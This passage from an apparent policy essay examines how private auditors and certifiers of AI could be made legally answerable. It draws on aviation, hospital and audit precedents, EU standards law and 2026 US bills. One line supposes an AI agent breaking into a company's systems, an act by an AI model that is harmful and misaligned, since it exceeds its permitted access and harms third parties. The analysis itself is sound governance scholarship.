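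The FAA also lacked information it needed. In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that it could activate at low speeds and move the tail much further. Some of the FAA officials who decided what pilots should learn did not know this, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A panel of experts from ten aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA's limited involvement had left it unable to assess independently whether Boeing's work on the system was adequate.

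The FAA could have taken back any of the delegated work or refused to certify the aircraft, so the arrangement would probably have satisfied the private nondelegation doctrine. But an agency can't use its legal power to overrule a private body if it doesn't know there is anything to overrule. Congress tightened the system in 2020, and the FAA must now approve the individuals who act for it inside manufacturers.

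Before the 737 MAX crashes, passengers could not have asked a court to examine software that even the pilots did not know about. Afterward, the victims' families could sue Boeing, but the Supreme Court had already made it very hard to sue the government. In United States v. Varig Airlines (1984), relatives of people killed by a fire on a Boeing 707 argued that federal officials should never have certified its lavatory waste bin. The Court held unanimously that the government was immune because Congress had let the agency decide how closely to check manufacturers' work.

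### Where private checking has worked

Delegation in aviation also has a strong record. Manufacturers' employees have certified parts of aircraft for the US government for decades, and no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. Pilot training, independent accident investigations and many other things contributed too. The risk of a crash gives manufacturers a strong reason to find their own mistakes, whereas the developer of a hiring program that unfairly rejects women may never learn of the problem.

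Hospitals allow a direct comparison between private and public inspectors. To receive payments from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, a hospital needs either an inspection by a state agency or accreditation from an approved private body, most often the Joint Commission. In a 2018 *BMJ* study, Miranda Lam and colleagues used the records of about 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over to compare 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that states had inspected.

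Among patients with one of 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days of admission to an accredited hospital, compared with 10.6% at state-inspected hospitals. The researchers did not consider this difference statistically significant. The readmission rate was slightly lower for accredited hospitals, at 22.4% compared with 23.2%. The death rate after common operations was 2.4% for both groups, and patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher.

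Private accreditors therefore seem to do about as well as state inspectors, but hospitals choose who inspects them, so the two groups may differ in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The study does not show that either kind of inspection makes hospitals safer. Government inspectors also revisit a sample of accredited hospitals. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2017 that about 350 hospitals kept their Joint Commission accreditation in 2014 even though inspectors found them breaking Medicare's rules that year.

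When a psychiatric hospital in Trenton, New Jersey, lost its accreditation in the 1970s, its patients lost federal benefits. They sued, arguing that the government had unlawfully handed the decision to a private body. The patients had standing because the accreditor's decision had cost them money. But in Cospito v. Heckler (1984), a federal appeals court rejected their claim, largely because the health secretary could still order a separate inspection and reach a different conclusion. The court did not ask whether the accreditor had judged the hospital correctly.

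Financial auditing offers the best evidence that inspecting auditors helps. In 2002, Congress created a private non-profit board under the Securities and Exchange Commission to inspect firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Some foreign governments, including China's, kept its inspectors out for years. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with those it could not. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported weaknesses in clients' financial controls. They had not volunteered for inspection, so the difference is unlikely to arise only because they were more careful to begin with.

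### Errors that a court could have caught

Courts could have helped most where auditors avoided a legal question. Judges are well placed to decide whether seven illegal posts a year is too generous a definition of "frequently", or whether an auditor may skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it. They could also quash a certificate issued by an obviously biased certifier, or require an official body to consider a complaint it had ignored. In New York, a judge could rule on whether the hiring law covers a particular kind of software, which employers have so far mostly decided for themselves.

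They could do much less about fabricated pollution readings, hidden fire tests or a simulator result that never reached the FAA. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose documents, but the claimant normally needs some evidence of wrongdoing first. The French women who won against TÜV over breast implants could rely on a criminal investigation.

The prospect of review might make auditors more careful even if few people sued, but none of these studies tested that. Albert describes a case in which legal risk seems to have had the opposite effect. He suggests that accounting firms withheld opinions on matters under investigation partly because they could face legal challenges if a clear opinion later conflicted with the Commission's findings.

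The rules on who can sue would also affect which mistakes auditors worry about. If, in practice, only developers could seek review, auditors would face lawsuits for being too strict but almost never for being too lenient. That would add to the pressure to be lenient that auditors already feel from clients who can replace them.

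## What would make private AI oversight answerable?

Supporters of private oversight generally accept that auditors are lenient with clients who can replace them. They would rather redesign the arrangement than abandon it, because they doubt that officials can keep up with AI on their own.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023) make the most developed version of this case in *Regulatory Markets*. Gillian Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies such a market would regulate. They argue that governments cannot turn broad legal goals into technical requirements fast enough, but that when governments leave this work to industry committees, private people make choices about values that voters should control.

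Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the goals and leave the methods to licensed private regulators. A government might cap the accident rate of self-driving cars, or forbid hiring practices that put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of several competing regulators, which could impose requirements and collect fines. A company could switch to a cheaper regulator but not, in theory, to a laxer one, because a regulator that missed the government's goals would risk its licence.

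This would leave elected governments with more control than they have in the European system, where a committee may decide what counts as appropriate accuracy. But it works only if officials can measure the results. They can count car accidents, but Hadfield and Clark's own example for advanced models is much harder to measure. Private testers would have to justify "high confidence" that terrorists could not use a model to make biological weapons, and a government expert group would decide what that phrase means. The experts would mostly judge the testers' methods, much as UKAS was supposed to do with the certifier of Grenfell Tower's cladding.

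Letting companies choose their regulator also resembles Gujarat's failed system, so much depends on how well the government audits the regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of such a market, warns against rewarding regulators only for catching violations, because companies would adjust their behaviour to how hard the regulators looked. It recommends rewarding regulators unless they miss something they should have caught, which would still require the government to find what they missed.

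*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary market of private oversight bodies, in which participating developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Its main argument for competition is that rival bodies would discover new ways to govern with AI. But if a customer used a certified model to defraud someone, the victim could lose the claim against the developer, and with it perhaps the only chance to have a court examine the certificate.

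### A buffer against politicians

In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in Trump v. Slaughter that the President could dismiss a federal trade commissioner over policy, even though Congress had limited such dismissals. Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* that the ruling ended hopes of an independent federal commission for AI, an idea with bipartisan support. Congress must now choose between an agency that the President controls and a scheme that gives private bodies part of the work.

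Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, thinks two events in 2026 showed the danger of direct political control. In February, Anthropic refused some of the Defense Department's contract terms, and the Defense Secretary declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign firms. A federal court blocked the move. In June, three days after Anthropic launched its most capable models, the Commerce Secretary ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national worldwide, which in practice meant withdrawing the models. Anthropic says the order did not describe the security problem in any detail.

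An outside auditor that officials could not abruptly dismiss might have given the public an independent account of the risk. Wilf-Townsend calls this a partial buffer and wants a federal agency to keep the final say. He also warns that a badly designed private scheme could easily be worse than a well-structured public agency.

Insulating an auditor from political pressure also makes it less accountable to voters. A long contract, for example, protects an honest auditor from punishment but makes it harder to remove an incompetent one. The auditor's independence is also limited, because under the private nondelegation doctrine a federal agency must be able to overrule it, and since Slaughter the President can usually dismiss whoever runs the agency. The auditor's best protection may be the power to publish its findings, since officials would then have to reject them in public. For that to work,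 Illinois would need to change its law, which lets the developer redact the report first.

### Power to reopen an audit

Congress could let an agency reject or reopen any audit finding. This would protect the scheme from a nondelegation challenge and give developers a government decision to contest. But a person harmed by a lenient audit would gain nothing if the agency left the audit alone, because courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to act.

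The Clean Air Act provides a way round that presumption. State regulators issue operating permits to large polluters, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can object. If it does not, anyone may petition it to do so, normally on a point raised during the public consultation. The EPA has 60 days to grant or refuse the petition, and the petitioner can challenge a refusal in court. A similar rule for AI audits would let people require a regulator that had not acted to give a reasoned decision, which a court could review.

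Petitioners would need to know what the auditor had found, so the agency would have to publish a usable summary. It would also need staff who could repeat the tests. The EPA often misses its 60-day deadline, and an AI agency might do no better. An official could also reopen a sound audit to harass a company the President dislikes. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring new evidence and published reasons.

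### A right of appeal

The EU could close part of its accountability gap with a short amendment to Article 44 of the AI Act, letting competitors and affected people appeal against notified bodies' decisions. Legislators could also copy the rule in data-protection law that lets people sue an authority over how it decides their complaint. That would help a rejected job applicant more than the right to appeal, because no outside body certifies hiring systems.

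In *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a position paper for the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) ask Germany to press the European Commission to require outside audits of all high-risk systems, which the Commission can do without new legislation. They cite Rotterdam's system for detecting welfare fraud, which singled out people on low incomes, a harm that internal checks neither detected nor disclosed. Their argument is persuasive, although two of the nine authors work for a company in the TÜV group, which sells testing and certification.

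In the United States, the main obstacle to a broad right of appeal is standing. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. Congress had given them a right to sue, but in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses had suffered a real injury, so the other 6,332 could not claim damages in federal court. Someone who merely fears unfair treatment by an audited system would face the same obstacle. State courts can set looser rules, so Connecticut could offer such people an appeal in its own courts if it made its verification pilot permanent.

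Appeals would take certifiers time and money, and they would probably pass the expense on to their clients. A start-up waiting to bring its only product to market might notice the added expense, but a large developer would hardly notice it.

### Declaring the auditor a public body

Britain's Parliament could pass a law stating that AI certifiers perform a public function, as it did for care homes. Developers and affected people could then rely on their Convention rights directly against the certifier, without first arguing over YL or Holmcroft. Some certifiers might refuse the work or charge more for it.

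Congress can't redefine state action so easily, but it can impose similar duties by statute. Private accreditors decide which American colleges qualify for federal student aid, and federal law requires them to follow due process. A college about to lose accreditation can appeal to a panel whose members had no part in the original decision and must avoid conflicts of interest. It can then go to federal court. Its students have no equivalent right, even though they may lose their funding.

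An AI law on that model would mainly help developers unless Congress named other claimants. Holding the standards body to the Constitution as if it were a government agency wouldn't help an ignored complainant much more, because under DeShaney even an agency usually doesn't violate the Constitution by failing to protect someone.

### Public appointment and payment

The Gujarat experiment suggests that assigning auditors by lottery and paying them from a common fund would help everyone who depends on strict audits. It would also help competitors who suspect a rival has bought a lenient report. Developers would lose their choice of auditor and some bargaining power over confidentiality.

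The legal obstacles to public appointment are small, because being selected by the government would not make a private firm a state actor or, probably, a federal officer. Public appointment would reduce errors, but for the same reason it would not give anyone a new way to challenge those that remain. A levy on developers could cover the cost, much as the United States already funds the board that inspects its financial auditors with a fee on listed companies and brokers.

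The market for auditing the most advanced models may be too small for a lottery. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five such developers and suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. A lottery makes more sense for hiring software, which has many developers and needs simpler tests.

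### Open standards and wider participation

Anyone who wants to challenge a standard must first be able to read it. After the Public.Resource.Org ruling, the EU's harmonised standards should be free to read once they have legal effect. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that a non-profit could post standards online for free if the law had incorporated them. Standards bodies rely partly on sales, so free access costs them income, which governments could replace with grants. Berendt and colleagues would add a central register of audit results, open to affected people and, where appropriate, to the public. A job applicant's lawyer could then find out what the auditor had checked, although trade secrets would limit what the register could disclose.

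Critics disagree about whether affected groups should help write standards or committees should stop deciding questions of rights. *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, drew on interviews with a few people involved in standards work, including members of the European committee, JTC 21. They tended to avoid deciding what terms like "appropriate" accuracy meant because they felt they had no right to. James Davenport, a computer scientist on the committee, pointed out that neither British nor EU law specifies whether a shortlisting program should pick equal numbers of men and women or reflect the mix of applicants, which leaves the choice to the program's developer.

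The Institute proposed that the EU fund more groups to take part in standards work, beyond the current four, and suggested a central hub to train newcomers. Legislators could fund more groups by amending one regulation, but they cannot easily give these groups a vote, because the votes belong to the national standards institutes. Participation costs money and slows agreement, though one committee member thought that better standards would justify the delay. Participation also gives nobody a claim in court, and it might even weaken a later challenge, because the Commission could answer that consumer groups had taken part.

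*The role of standards and standardisation processes*, by the European digital-rights network EDRi with ANEC and the European Disability Forum, took a harder line on the draft AI Act. It argued that fundamental rights lie outside the expertise of standards bodies and should stay out of technical standards. It also called for removing a presumption of conformity from the draft. If legislators abolished the presumption now, a regulator would have to judge a hiring program without first assuming it was lawful. Developers would lose the certainty they had paid for, and small developers would find it hardest to replace.

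Chiara Giovannini of ANEC told the Ada Lovelace Institute that if politicians want to make public policy through standards and rely on civil society to speak for the public, they must fund civil society properly. Otherwise, she said, they should keep public policy out of standards.

### Rules written by the Commission

The Ada Lovelace Institute also wanted the European Commission to make more use of common specifications, the technical rules it can write itself, and to consult widely on them. It suggested a public benchmarking institute that could decide what level of error is acceptable. Common specifications would help anyone who could get a case before a national court, because the Court of Justice would clearly have the power to rule on whether their content is valid, without first deciding whether it may judge a text that belongs to CEN.

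Claimants would still need standing to go straight to the EU courts, and Article 41 lets the Commission act only when the standards bodies have failed. Legislators could relax that condition, at least for questions of fundamental rights. The Commission would have to hire or borrow specialists to write the rules, which would not necessarily be better than those of the standards bodies. The Institute noted that the national representatives who vote on such measures tend to come from trade and economy ministries. A rejected applicant might therefore find the Commission's figure for bias as disappointing as a committee's, but she could challenge it more easily.

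### Complaints about a treaty body

The UN responded to the Kadi litigation with a remedy that an AI inspectorate could copy. In 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from its al-Qaeda sanctions list. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the sanctions lapse after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee agrees to keep them or one of them refers the case to the Council. A similar office could help an accused developer, particularly if the ombudsperson could see evidence the inspectors withheld from the developer.

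People harmed by a careless inspection would need a different body that could award compensation. The villagers in the Jam case complained to the International Finance Corporation's own ombudsman before they sued. The ombudsman found that the Corporation had not properly supervised the power plant project, but the Corporation's management rejected much of the criticism, and the villagers received nothing from the process. To do better, an AI claims panel would need a budget and the power to make binding decisions.

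The member states would have to agree to all this when they negotiated the treaty, since they could not easily add it later. Under Waite and Kennedy, a panel that looked respectable but seldom helped anyone could leave claimants worse off by strengthening the organisation's claim to immunity.

### Direct regulation and the bills in Congress

A government could avoid many of these problems by doing the work itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

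Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organizations. The original, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would have overridden new state laws on third-party auditing, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supported the bill. Andrew Freedman, whose organization Fathom promotes independent verification, praised the July bill in a statement that Capitol Releases published. He argued that no legislature could write perfect rules for such a fast-moving technology, and that a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" would work better.

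Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use independent verifiers, but developers would need government approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had called for independent monitors inside AI companies. Under the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, government staff would test models inside the companies. Its sponsors promise due process and civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

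Developers would gain the most from a change to direct regulation, because government evaluators must respect the Fourth Amendment and courts can normally review a refusal to approve a model. The Commerce Department issued the June order against Anthropic, so the bills would give more power to the officials whose conduct worried Wilf-Townsend. But if Congress attached clear conditions to that power, a judge could check the next order against them.

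Someone who thinks a model is too dangerous would probably do best under the MONITOR Act, because approval is a government decision that a person with standing could ask a court to set aside as arbitrary. Under the SAFE AI Act, a model could reach the market because officials had decided not to stop it, and courts would be reluctant to review that decision. The act makes up for this by holding developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would help the victim of an AI agent that broke into a company's systems, but probably not a woman whom a hiring program marked down as its developer intended.

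One disadvantage of direct regulation is that a person with a physical injury may have a weaker claim against a careless official than against a careless private auditor, who does not automatically share the immunity that protected the government in Varig Airlines.

*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force. The force has set a deadline of 31 December for developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors. None of the three bills will be law by then, so the auditors could start work before Congress has decided who may appeal against their findings.

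### Who would use the courts?

The strongest objection to nearly all these remedies is that large developers would use them most. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban because the agency had not justified it well enough. The EPA barely used that power again before Congress rewrote the law in 2016. An AI developer with billions of dollars at stake could contest every unfavourable audit, and an auditor expecting a lawsuit might write a vaguer report, as the accounting firms that audited online platforms may have done.

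The asbestos case involved a public regulator, however, so a government that gave up private auditors would still face the problem. Legislators can limit the delay by keeping an order in force during an appeal and by setting short deadlines for the court. Keeping the order in force is harsh on a developer whose model is safe because, as the D.C. Circuit reasoned in Alpine, a business may not survive long enough to win. A fair compromise might keep a block in force only where the agency has confirmed it after a brief review of the evidence.

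Stopping wealthy companies from dominating the cases is harder. Affected people gain little from a right of appeal if they cannot pay for a lawyer or an expert. Berendt and colleagues recommend public money for ombudsperson offices and for civil society groups that support claimants. This would cost governments far less than building a testing agency, but it would also fund lawsuits against their own regulators, which may be why so few of these proposals mention it.
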